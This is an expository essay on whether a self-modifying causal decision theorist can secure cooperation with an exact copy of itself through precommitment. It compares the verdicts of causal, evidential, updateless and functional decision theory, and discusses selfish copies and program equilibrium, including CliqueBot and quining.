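# Can precommitment replace updateless decision theory for cooperating with a copy of yourself?

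## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and what each decision theory says

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they betray each other than if they both stay loyal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard story, in which a prosecutor offers two accomplices the same bargain. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves the time. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Many people take the story to show a conflict between individual and group rationality.

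If you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you will either both cooperate or both defect, and you would rather both cooperate. An agent that reasons only about what its own act causes will still defect. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, was partly an attempt to avoid that result. In March 2013, a commenter in an open thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, objected that no new theory is needed, because an agent able to rewrite itself can simply bind itself to cooperate with everyone who shares the same commitment. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the existing theories recommend against a copy, and on what it takes to bind oneself.

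### The payoffs and the argument for defecting

The numbers below are utilities, meaning that they already measure everything a player cares about. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma solely because of the order of its payoffs. Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* gives that order in general form: a player gets the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector.

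The case for defecting is a dominance argument. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You get more by defecting in both cases, so you should defect however likely the other player is to cooperate.

This reasoning also assumes that the other player's act stays the same whichever way you choose. Hardly anyone would question that assumption for strangers in separate cells, but the whole dispute is about whether it holds when the other player is your copy.

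### An exact copy

In the copy prisoner's dilemma, you play once against a player that runs the same program as you and receives the same inputs. The two of you have no contact, and each of you cares only about your own payoff.

The inputs must be identical because two runs of the same program can produce different outputs if, for example, a red lamp is on in one room and off in the other. The lack of contact means that your act has no causal influence on your copy's act. The dilemma also requires selfishness. If you valued your copy's payoff as much as your own, cooperation would dominate, because it would give a total of 6 rather than 5 if the copy cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if it defects.

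The link is easiest to see in a deterministic version. Someone copies an AI system that wants money only for itself, puts the copy too far away for any signal to arrive in time, and shows both systems the same simulated room with a whiteboard. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one system writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Even if they were offered ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, they would fail, because each would try the same trick at the same moment. For the same reason, they make the same choice about the money, so the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 in the matrix above cannot occur.

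The four theories divide as follows, where *p* is the probability you assign to your copy's cooperating before you have decided.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory (CDT) | The act whose causal consequences are best in expectation | 3*p* | 4*p* + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential decision theory (EDT) | The act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
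| Updateless decision theory (UDT) | The policy that looks best from the prior, before any observation, counting every place where the same decision procedure runs | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | The best output for its decision function, given that every system computing that function returns the same output | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

### Why a causal reasoner defects

A CDT agent calculates each act's expected payoff while holding constant *p*, the probability that its copy cooperates, because nothing it does can change *p*. Cooperating pays 3 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 3*p*. Defecting pays 5 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by *p* + 1, which is between 1 and 2 for every value of *p*. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) do the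 same calculation with slightly different payoffs and get 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting.

The formal version uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The two players' choices have common causes (here, the program and its inputs), so arrows run from those causes to both choices. To evaluate an act, the CDT agent cuts every arrow leading into its own choice, sets that choice by hand, and works out the effects. The copy's choice isn't one of those effects, so it stays the same whichever act the agent evaluates. The cut also removes the agent's choice from the influence of the program it shares with the copy, and that shared program is what distinguishes the copy from other opponents.

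The two resulting forecasts cannot both be right, and sometimes both are wrong. If *p* is one half, for example, the CDT agent values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, but it would actually receive 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if the program defects.

Many philosophers accept that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject this view, describe CDT as the academic standard and name Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and James Joyce among the defenders of defecting. Lewis compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. His *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by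 side, one per prisoner, with each prisoner in the role of the other's predictor. Lewis called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational, though he granted that this was controversial.

Defenders of CDT accept that cooperating copies end up richer, but deny that this settles which choice is rational. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it is rational to take both because this guarantees a thousand dollars more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million and most who take both leave with a thousand. On this view, some situations give better options to people who choose irrationally. Similarly, a defector who receives 1 in the copy case can say that her copy defected and that cooperating against a defector pays 0.

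The reply is that she could never have cooperated while her copy defected. Leslie (1991) argued along these lines about an exact double in the other half of a symmetrical universe. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing", which involves no true causation but guarantees an outcome just as well. He also complained that Lewis did not accept what his own points implied.

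The impossibility of one-sided defection isn't enough to justify cooperating. If the program is in fact going to defect, mutual cooperation is impossible too, and mutual defection is the only possible outcome. Soares and Fallenstein concede the general difficulty that a deterministic procedure selects exactly one action, and nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of what would have happened if it had selected another. One still has to say which facts to hold constant while imagining the alternative. The best reason for holding constant the match between your act and the copy's is that you know about it before you decide, whereas you find out what your program does only by deciding. CDT wrongly does the reverse, holding the copy's act constant and letting the match vary.

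### Cooperation as good news

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose. Against an exact copy, it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating, because the copy would cooperate too, and 1 from defecting, because the copy would also defect. It therefore cooperates.

The same method covers imperfect copies. Let *r* be the probability that the other player's act matches yours, whichever act you choose. Cooperating is then worth 3*r*, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is worth more when *r* exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. Soares and Fallenstein use a figure of 90 percent to show that the copy need not be perfect. At that figure, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4.

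The standing objection to EDT is that it recommends what Lewis called managing the news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. It loses a pleasure without improving its health. Anyone who cooperates with a copy on purely evidential grounds has to explain why that isn't the same mistake.

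### Choosing for every instance at once

Wei Dai's proposal considers a decision algorithm, S, that knows its own source code, has received an input X, and must return an output. Its choice of output has consequences wherever a program calls S with X, and wherever a differently written but logically equivalent program runs. S finds these places in the possible worlds it cares about and picks the output under which those worlds go best.

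In the dilemma against a copy, the world is a short program that calls S once for each player, with the same input, and then looks up the payoffs. If S returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and you receive 3. If it returns "defect", both defect and you receive 1. This is true whichever call is you. Neither call affects the other, but their outputs are logically dependent because the same computation produces both.

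Randomizing doesn't improve on this. Suppose the two copies have independent coins and both follow the policy of cooperating with probability *x*. Each then expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which rises all the way to 3 at *x* = 1. (With a much larger prize for one-sided defection, a mixed policy could do better.)

UDT combines this counting of instances with a second idea, that the agent should choose from the prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. A wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over world-histories. Wei Dai's first example in the 2009 post, counterfactual mugging, illustrates the second idea. You start with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for the $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that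 you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this and then considers the consequences of paying sees only a $100 loss. A UDT agent pays because, judged from the prior, a policy of paying leaves it with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

A decision theory can use one of these ideas without the other. Soares and Fallenstein treat them as separate insights, which they call "policy selection" and "logical counterfactuals". The table in riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019) lists Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory as using logical counterfactuals but still updating on observations. Cooperating with a copy requires only counting instances, since neither player has seen anything that would make the prior matter.

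Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT, a close relative of UDT, with a twin prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000. Their FDT agent reasons that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, asks how it should end, and decides that it should end in cooperation. For Newcomb's problem, they compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but it would be silly to imagine them giving different answers to the same sum. The comparison also applies to the twins, because they compute the same decision function.

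Unlike EDT, FDT distinguishes the twin from the lesion, because only the twin computes your decision function. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with the twin and smokes, while an EDT agent cooperates and abstains. FDT and UDT differ less, and they agree when the other player is an exact copy. In the discussion under riceissa's comparison, Wei Dai explained that he prefers to condition on a statement of the form "this source code outputs this policy", under uncertainty about logic itself, and that he isn't persuaded by FDT's reliance on causal graphs.

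### Prisoners who are not copies

None of this shows that people in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas should cooperate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026), the statistician Radford Neal argues that they should not. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorized a payment of a million dollars to the other. A change in company policy then lets each of them cancel that payment and send herself a thousand dollars instead. They care only about money, will never meet again, and know little about how the other makes decisions. Neal thinks both should take the thousand.

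Neal grants that EDT may favour cooperation here. Suppose Alice thinks Sue will cooperate with probability *p*, and that learning of her own cooperation would raise *p* by δ while learning of her own defection would lower it by δ. If Sue's cooperation is worth a million to Alice and defecting gains Alice a thousand, EDT favours cooperation when δ is above 0.0005. Neal calculates that an EDT agent in Alice's position would still cooperate if her experience amounted to having watched fewer than about a thousand people in the same position, half of whom cooperated, because her own choice would still be strong enough evidence about Sue's.

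That result depends heavily on the lopsided stakes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the same model, and *p* at one half, an EDT agent cooperates only if δ exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21. Experience equivalent to having watched just two people, one who cooperated and one who defected, already makes δ too small, since cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting about 2.33. So with these payoffs even an EDT agent would defect on a stranger about whom it knew next to nothing. Any force the argument for cooperating has comes from knowing a great deal about the other player.

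Neal's reason for defecting does not depend on the size of the shift. If pairs of embezzlers are drawn at random from one population, some fraction of whom cooperate, the cooperators will on average end up with a thousand dollars less than the defectors. They would come out ahead only if the population were divided into groups with different habits and people mostly met members of their own group, and cooperating doesn't move anyone into a more cooperative group. For strangers this seems right. A causal reasoner could say the same of copies, since each pair of copies is a group of two whose habits were already in place. But the habit of a pair of copies is the output of the reasoning you are now carrying out, so asking which group you are in amounts to asking what to do.

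Neal defends two-boxing except when prediction is nearly perfect. He argues that a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating your thoughts, in which case you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. If you may be the simulation, your choice may cause the million to be in the box, so CDT favours taking one box, by $499,500 in his calculation. This argument doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate in the copy prisoner's dilemma. Neal's simulated participant aims to increase the real one's winnings, but selfish copies each care only about their own payoff, and whichever copy you are, cooperating raises only the other's.

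### Intentions, plans and precommitments

A CDT agent that expects to meet its copy on Friday might resolve on Monday to cooperate. On Friday it compares 3*p* with 4*p* + 1 again, finds that defecting is better, and defects. Its copy made the same resolution and defects for the same reason. Later reasoning can overturn an intention, and it can also overturn a plan, which is an ordered set of intentions. Neal includes this freedom to reconsider in his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Participants may have made up their minds before they enter the room, but they can still reach a different conclusion.

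A precommitment removes that freedom by fixing a later act in advance. An agent that can rewrite its own program might replace all of its Friday deliberation with the single output "cooperate". It may still be able to calculate on Friday that defecting would give it a higher payoff, but the calculation no longer controls what it does.

Posting a bond works differently, by changing the payoffs. If you forfeit more than 2 units whenever you defect, cooperating becomes the dominant act and a CDT agent will cooperate. The agent still chooses in the ordinary way, and it would defect again if someone offered to refund the bond.

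CDT agents will bind themselves when doing so causes something good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering one a binding precommitment to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, which takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The agent accepts because being bound makes the million much more likely to be there. It declines a similar precommitment never to smoke in the lesion problem, because being bound would not improve its health.

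An agent can therefore act as a UDT agent would without adopting UDT. The LessWrong post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls a policy "UDT-like" if it selects the same actions as some updateless agent's policy, whether or not the agent following it is updateless. One motive it lists for following such a policy is the wish to commit now to what one would otherwise fail to do later. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its agents don't need binding precommitments and can adopt the best disposition on the spot, even if the dilemma is unexpected.

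## Committing before the copy is made

In 2013, a commenter who claimed to be a novice at decision theory but competent at game theory doubted one of the standard arguments for UDT. The argument is that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself can stop defecting against its copy by becoming a UDT agent. The commenter objected that such an agent can also make precommitments as strong as it likes. It can add "I will cooperate with everyone who shares this precommitment" to its program without changing anything else. If someone then copies the agent, the copy has the same line, and the two cooperate. On this view, the ability to self-modify solves the problem, and adopting UDT is only one way to use that ability.

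The shared commitment is the quoted sentence with "and defect otherwise" added. It refers to itself, but this causes no trouble when the other agent's text is identical. The commenter's footnote made an exception for partners who would use their gains to harm you. The commenter did not explain why a CDT agent would want to bind itself to an act it will think is a mistake when the time comes.

### Why a causal reasoner would commit

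Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, someone copies it on Wednesday, and the two instances play on Friday. Only one program exists on Monday, and both instances will run whatever the agent writes into it, so the rewrite causes both Friday acts. If the agent does nothing, it can foresee that both instances will reason causally and defect, for a payoff of 1. If it installs the shared commitment, both will cooperate, for a payoff of 3, so a CDT agent commits.

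On both days, the agent judges a choice by its effects. On Monday, before the copy is made, those effects include what the copy will do. By Friday, the agent can no longer affect what the copy does, so it treats the copy's act as fixed.

An agent that waits until Thursday, after the copying, can bind only itself. It therefore faces the same comparison as on Friday, 3*p* against 4*p* + 1, and refuses to commit to cooperating. Committing only if the copy has done the same wouldn't help, because the two have no contact and neither could check. The same problem arises with an older version of the program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who studies a stolen copy of the agent's original source code, from before any self-modification. A CDT agent sees no causal link between its new commitment and what the old code does. Replies to the 2013 comment made the same point about predictors.

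Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a larger game in which twenty participants each choose between giving every other participant $2 and taking $5. Each gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. One morning Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tells you that tomorrow you will play for a thousand times those amounts against 19 atom-by-atom copies of you that it will make overnight. Omega leaves you a book that teaches you to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If you are a CDT agent and ignore the book, everyone takes and you get $5,000. If you use it to commit to giving before nightfall, everyone gives and you get $38,000. In Oesterheld's causal graph, arrows run from the precommitment to all the participants' decisions, and from those decisions to your payout.

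He adds that the agent doesn't need a new commitment for every such problem. At some time *t*, it could adopt a general rule of doing, in any later situation, whatever it would have committed to at *t*. The shared commitment is a much narrower change than this rule, which is part of its appeal for someone who wants to keep CDT.

Critics and defenders of CDT can agree that the agent should commit before the copy is made. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for advising agents to change how they decide as soon as possible. They name Burgess and Joyce as causal decision theorists who accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational.

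### How much the commitment is worth

So far the agent has been certain of meeting its copy. Now suppose that with probability *q* its opponent on Friday will be a stranger who always defects, and that the agent can tell whether an opponent shares its commitment. It has three options on Monday.

| What the agent installs | Against its copy | Against the stranger | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
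| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − *q*) |
| The shared commitment | 3 | 1 | 3(1 − *q*) + *q* |

The condition in the shared commitment raises the expected value by *q*, the difference between the third and second rows. Without the condition, committing is worse than doing nothing whenever *q* is above two thirds. At *q* = 0.9, an agent that always cooperates expects 0.3, one that does nothing expects 1, and one with the shared commitment expects 1.2.

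The shared commitment never does worse than no commitment in this setting, so the only reason to decline it is what the agent must give up to make it. The commitment gains 2(1 − *q*) over doing nothing, and a CDT agent should give up any amount less than that to make it. The limit is 1 unit if the stranger is as likely as the copy, and 0.02 if the agent meets its copy only one time in a hundred.

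*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this penalty as a handicap specific to CDT. A CDT agent whose promises nobody can enforce must accept a penalty to limit its own options, while an FDT agent avoids the penalty because it needs no commitment.

In this game, an FDT agent expects 3 − 2*q*. A CDT agent expects 3 − 2*q* − *c* if it commits, where *c* is the payoff it gives up to do so, and 1 if it doesn't. Its handicap is therefore *c* or 2(1 − *q*), whichever is smaller. For a program that can edit itself at will, *c* may be close to zero. The 2013 commenter is then nearly right about the payoffs, as long as the agent has a chance to commit on Monday.

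### An agent that cares only about the original

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. From a causal point of view, you should not take the brand if someone offers it, because taking it does not make anyone else cooperate. But if you and the other agent had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of its descendants to take every such brand they could get. An agent about to be copied is in the same position as the ancestor, and the shared commitment is a brand it can make for itself.

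An agent would want the shared commitment if it cared equally about the original and the copy. Suppose instead that the agent on Monday cares only about the original, and that on Friday each instance will know which one it is, perhaps because the copy wakes up in a different building. The agent can then write "if I am the copy, cooperate; if I am the original, defect" into its program. The original gets 5 and the copy gets 0, so the agent prefers this to the shared commitment, which would give the original only 3. The agent only needs to bind the copy, because the original will defect on Friday anyway.

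This is a gap in the 2013 argument. The shared commitment is still better than doing nothing, but a CDT agent picks the best act available to it, and an agent that can make any precommitment can also make the lopsided one. The more freely the agent can rewrite itself, the harder it is to rule out the lopsided commitment.

The same gap affects Oesterheld's example. He supposes that you do not care about your copies, and concludes that you would still want both your future self and the copies to cooperate. But if you take while all 19 copies give, you get $43,000, compared with $38,000 if everyone gives. His conclusion requires that tomorrow's participants cannot tell which of them is the original, or that self-hypnosis cannot produce a commitment that depends on who the original is.

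Caring only about the original is an extreme case. Let *w* be the probability the agent assigns on Monday to turning out to be the original. An agent that finds this probability meaningless can read *w* as the share of its concern that goes to the original. If the instances can tell which they are, the agent can choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Original gets | Copy gets | Value on Monday |
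|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Original defects, copy cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5*w* |
| Original cooperates, copy defects | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − *w*) |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is best only when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 the second arrangement is better, and below 0.4 the third is. At *w* = 0.5, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 3, compared with 2.5 for the second and third arrangements.

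The width of this band depends on how tempting it is to defect alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, a lone defector gets only $1,000 more than the million from mutual cooperation, so sacrificing the copy is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 0.999. The threshold is much lower in Oesterheld's game. If only the original takes, it gets $43,000 and each copy gets $36,000, so the arrangement is worth more than $38,000 whenever *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the twenty has a *w* of 0.05, so it would still commit them all to give.

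None of this can happen if the instances can't tell which they are. *Decision Theories* compares decision theories as entries in a programming tournament that may include exact copies of your program. Your program can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, and you receive only the prizes the original wins. You therefore care only about the original, so *w* is 1, but you can't make the copy cooperate while the original defects, because both run the same program. You can only choose between 3, if both cooperate, and 1, if both defect.

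The copy prisoner's dilemma is also a case of this kind, because the inputs are identical. But its rules only describe Friday, and an agent with a high *w* has a reason to interfere on Wednesday. Writing "original" on its hand wouldn't work, since an atom-by-atom copy would have the same ink. Going to sleep in a room it will recognise might work if the copy will wake up somewhere else. So the agent must be unable to arrange a label for itself, in addition to nobody else supplying one.

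UDT has the same problem. A UDT agent's policy can depend on what it observes, including whether it is the original. If its utility function counts only the original's payoff, its best policy is to defect when it sees that it is the original and cooperate when it sees that it is the copy. The CDT agent commits to this same policy on Monday. The lopsided commitment is therefore no reason to prefer UDT to precommitment, because it comes from the agent's utility function, and the two methods agree when the utility function is the same.

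### Selfish preferences in identical code

One might object that two instances of the agent would have the same preferences because they run the same program, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma between them.

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, argues that two copies of an agent can have different goals. He treats a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to numbers, and considers an agent whose goal is something like "gain resources". If two copies of this agent share an environment, each pushes the world towards states in which it has the resources itself, so they optimise different utility functions.

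In the discussion below the post, Robert Miles traced this to words such as "me" and "I" in the code. "Maximise the resources that I have control over" doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until one specifies whose code it is. Vaniver compared the copies to two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in "my wallet" and end up fighting because those words point to different wallets. Vaniver was unsure how far the argument extends to agents without such pointers. Chris van Merwijk thought it extends to almost all possible agents, since being in different places is enough. Linda Linsefors gave the even simpler example of agents that learn from a reward signal, because each pursues its own signal. Armstrong makes the same point with two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong".

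Skalse's argument explains how the two instances can be selfish towards each other on Friday. It doesn't determine *w*, because on Monday there is only one wallet, and the agent has yet to work out which later wallet counts as its own. Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism for this reason. Even a selfish agent must care about some future version of itself, or it would hardly be making decisions, and there is more than one way to define that version. If physical continuity matters, an agent whose body stays where it is while someone builds a duplicate should set *w* at 1. If psychological continuity matters, the duplicate continues the agent as well as the original does, and nothing favours a value other than one half.

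The value of *w* also depends on how the agent's selfishness is designed. Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes three designs. The first agent values its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent, written in when the agent was created. The third starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If the second agent's description picks out the original, *w* is 1. The other two agents have no reason on Monday to favour the original, because both instances will have perceptions that continue the agent's own, and no observation has yet separated them.

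In a comment under the post, Wei Dai gives an example in which you are a perception-valuing egoist and someone is about to copy you. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, you want the chooser to give the other 2 units, since you might be either copy. Afterwards, the chooser takes the 1 unit if it is still this kind of egoist. So before the copying, you would want to become a different kind of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies choose whether to give, but the preferences before and after the copying conflict in the same way.

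Armstrong's own theory is more cautious about selfish copies than the 2013 comment. One of its principles is that an agent can commit to a future decision, whether by leaving money in escrow, making a public promise or rewiring its own motivation. He makes exceptions for future copies that don't remember the commitment or have different preferences, and says in a footnote that identical selfish copies do have different preferences. To cover them, he adds a principle that agents should make the same decision in any two situations with the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests that selfish agents might see the principle as a deal they would all like everyone to follow.

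### Adopting the copies' interests as your own

The commenter cousin_it replied to Skalse that two copies could end up with conflicting goals only if they weren't very smart. A very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before observing anything, to maximize a weighted sum of its copies' selfish utilities. It would weight each copy's utility by the prior probability of being that copy.

In the dilemma against a copy, this would mean valuing each outcome at *w* times the original's payoff plus 1 − *w* times the copy's, as in the four arrangements above. With equal weights, the agent values the other instance's payoff as much as its own, so cooperation dominates, and even a CDT agent cooperates on Friday without having bound itself. The change also affects choices outside this game, since in Wei Dai's example the same agent would give the other instance 2 units rather than keep 1.

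This result requires the prior to give the two instances equal or nearly equal weight. At *w* = 0.7, the original prefers to defect against a cooperating copy, by 3.5 to 3, and the copy still prefers to cooperate. The weighted sum then produces the lopsided arrangement without any binding. It removes the conflict between the instances, as cousin_it promised, but doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation. For artificial agents, the weights may be up to the designers. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that designers of AI systems have to specify where one agent ends and another begins, and what each should maximise.

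Skalse answered that agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. He agreed that adopting a shared utility function might be a way to do this with very few resources. But he thought this applied to any agents with different preferences, so the same reasoning would suggest that pairs of very intelligent agents with different goals are rare in general, which he evidently considered too strong a conclusion. cousin_it replied that copies are a special case because they reason identically before they observe anything, which leaves hardly any trade to arrange. Nobody could yet formalize such a trade between agents with different source code. This seems right, because identical programs arrive at the same weights without negotiating, while two strangers would have to agree on them.

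Van Merwijk had three further doubts. An agent may be unable to change its code without first observing something, for example if it has to reprogram itself through an external device. It may not know that it has copies. And changing its utility function may require a different architecture, as it would for two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt the average of their goals. cousin_it replied that he had mostly meant idealized UDT agents.

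That qualification is decisive for a CDT agent if both instances start up at the same moment. Each can change only its own utility function, without affecting the other's, so each would be giving up its own payoff for nothing. The CDT agent has to adopt the weighted sum, like the shared commitment, before it is copied.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will choose the shared commitment, and get mutual cooperation from it, under these conditions:

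- Its later reasoning cannot undo the rewrite.
- It commits before the copying, and whoever copies it works from the rewritten version.
- It realises in time that it may one day face a copy of itself.
- The commitment costs less than 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of meeting a defecting stranger instead of the copy.
- Each instance can tell an opponent that shares the commitment from one that doesn't.
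- The instances cannot tell which of them is the original, or else the agent gives the original a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 before the copying.

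## Writing the condition "everyone who shares this commitment"

An agent that holds the commitment must be able to tell who else holds it, so "shares" needs a meaning that a program can test. Such a meaning is hard to define because the commitment refers to itself. It is a promise to cooperate with everyone who shares that same promise, so the definition seems circular.

A simpler promise, "I will cooperate if and only if you do", doesn't settle what happens when two agents both make it, because they keep it whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one agent promises to match the other, and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of acts keeps both promises. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, look for combinations of acts that fit every program's condition. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's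 Dilemma*, object that there are often several such combinations, or none, so the search doesn't determine what a program should do.

The 2013 commenter's wording avoids this circularity. Its condition depends on what the other agent has committed to, which is fixed in that agent's program before either agent acts.

### Comparing the two texts

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program reads the other program's text and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Every program must eventually stop. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

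The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the two files:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other == my_own_text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Preston McAfee's *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984) and Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) contain versions of a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself. Tennenholtz rediscovered it, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, after the clique of identical programs.

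The expression "my_own_text" seems to require the program to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this by quining. The program has two parts, a block of instructions and a quotation of that block. The instructions write out the quotation once with its quotation marks, which reproduces the quotation, and once without, which reproduces the instructions. The program then has its own full text and can compare it with its opponent's. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that a program can do any computation on its own text that it could do on some other text. A precommitment can therefore refer to itself as "this precommitment", because the agent can write out the string those words stand for.

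If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If you submit anything else, your opponent's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so you get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which two selfish players cooperate in a single round. Tennenholtz remarks that this gives a precise meaning to instructions such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The condition becomes precise because it checks the text of the other player's program instead of the player's act.

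### Adopting a visible commitment

An agent that waits until Thursday, after the copying, has no causal reason to commit if the two instances have no contact. The program game changes this, because each program reads the other. Suppose each instance can still install the shared commitment on Thursday, with the same wording, where the other will read it before acting. An instance that doesn't install it will reason causally on Friday and defect.

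| | Other adopts | Other doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **You adopt** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **You don't adopt** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the other instance adopts the commitment, you get 3 by adopting it and 1 by refusing. If the other instance refuses, you get 1 either way. Adopting is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is sometimes better and never worse. A CDT agent can accept this argument because its commitment is an input to the other program and causes that program to cooperate. The agent doesn't have to believe the other is its copy, and it should adopt the commitment if there is any chance the other will.

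This holds only if you lose nothing by adopting. Let *a* be the probability that the other instance adopts, and let *c* be the payoff you lose by adopting. Adopting then changes your expected payoff by 2*a* − *c*. A CDT agent treats *a* as fixed, just as it did the probability that its copy would cooperate, and this can recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. If *c* is 0.5 and both copies start out with *a* at 0.2, each expects 0.9 from adopting and 1 from refusing. Both refuse, although they would each have had 2.5 if both had adopted. A UDT agent would adopt despite the loss, since it counts both instances when it chooses. The visible commitment makes up for a missed Monday only if *c* is small or the agent thinks its copy is likely enough to adopt.

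The matrix also has two equilibria, because nobody gains by being the only adopter. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the full program game, in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones. It also reports experiments showing that replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs with higher payoffs become more common, can lead a population to cooperation. In the adoption game, this happens because adopters average 1 + 2*a* when a fraction *a* of the population has adopted the commitment, while everyone else gets 1, so free adoption spreads from any starting share above zero.

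Duclaux and colleagues then limited what the programs could learn about each other. Greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable in equilibrium and led the evolutionary process to select more of it. With no transparency, their model reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a secret commitment can't influence anyone. The copy prisoner's dilemma is such a case because it rules out contact. So adopting the commitment late helps agents that can read each other, but not copies in sealed rooms.

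### The same commitment in different words

The adoption game assumed that both agents would write the same text. Exact copies with identical inputs will do so, character for character, without coordinating, because the same process chooses the wording in both. Any other pair would have to agree on the wording in advance.

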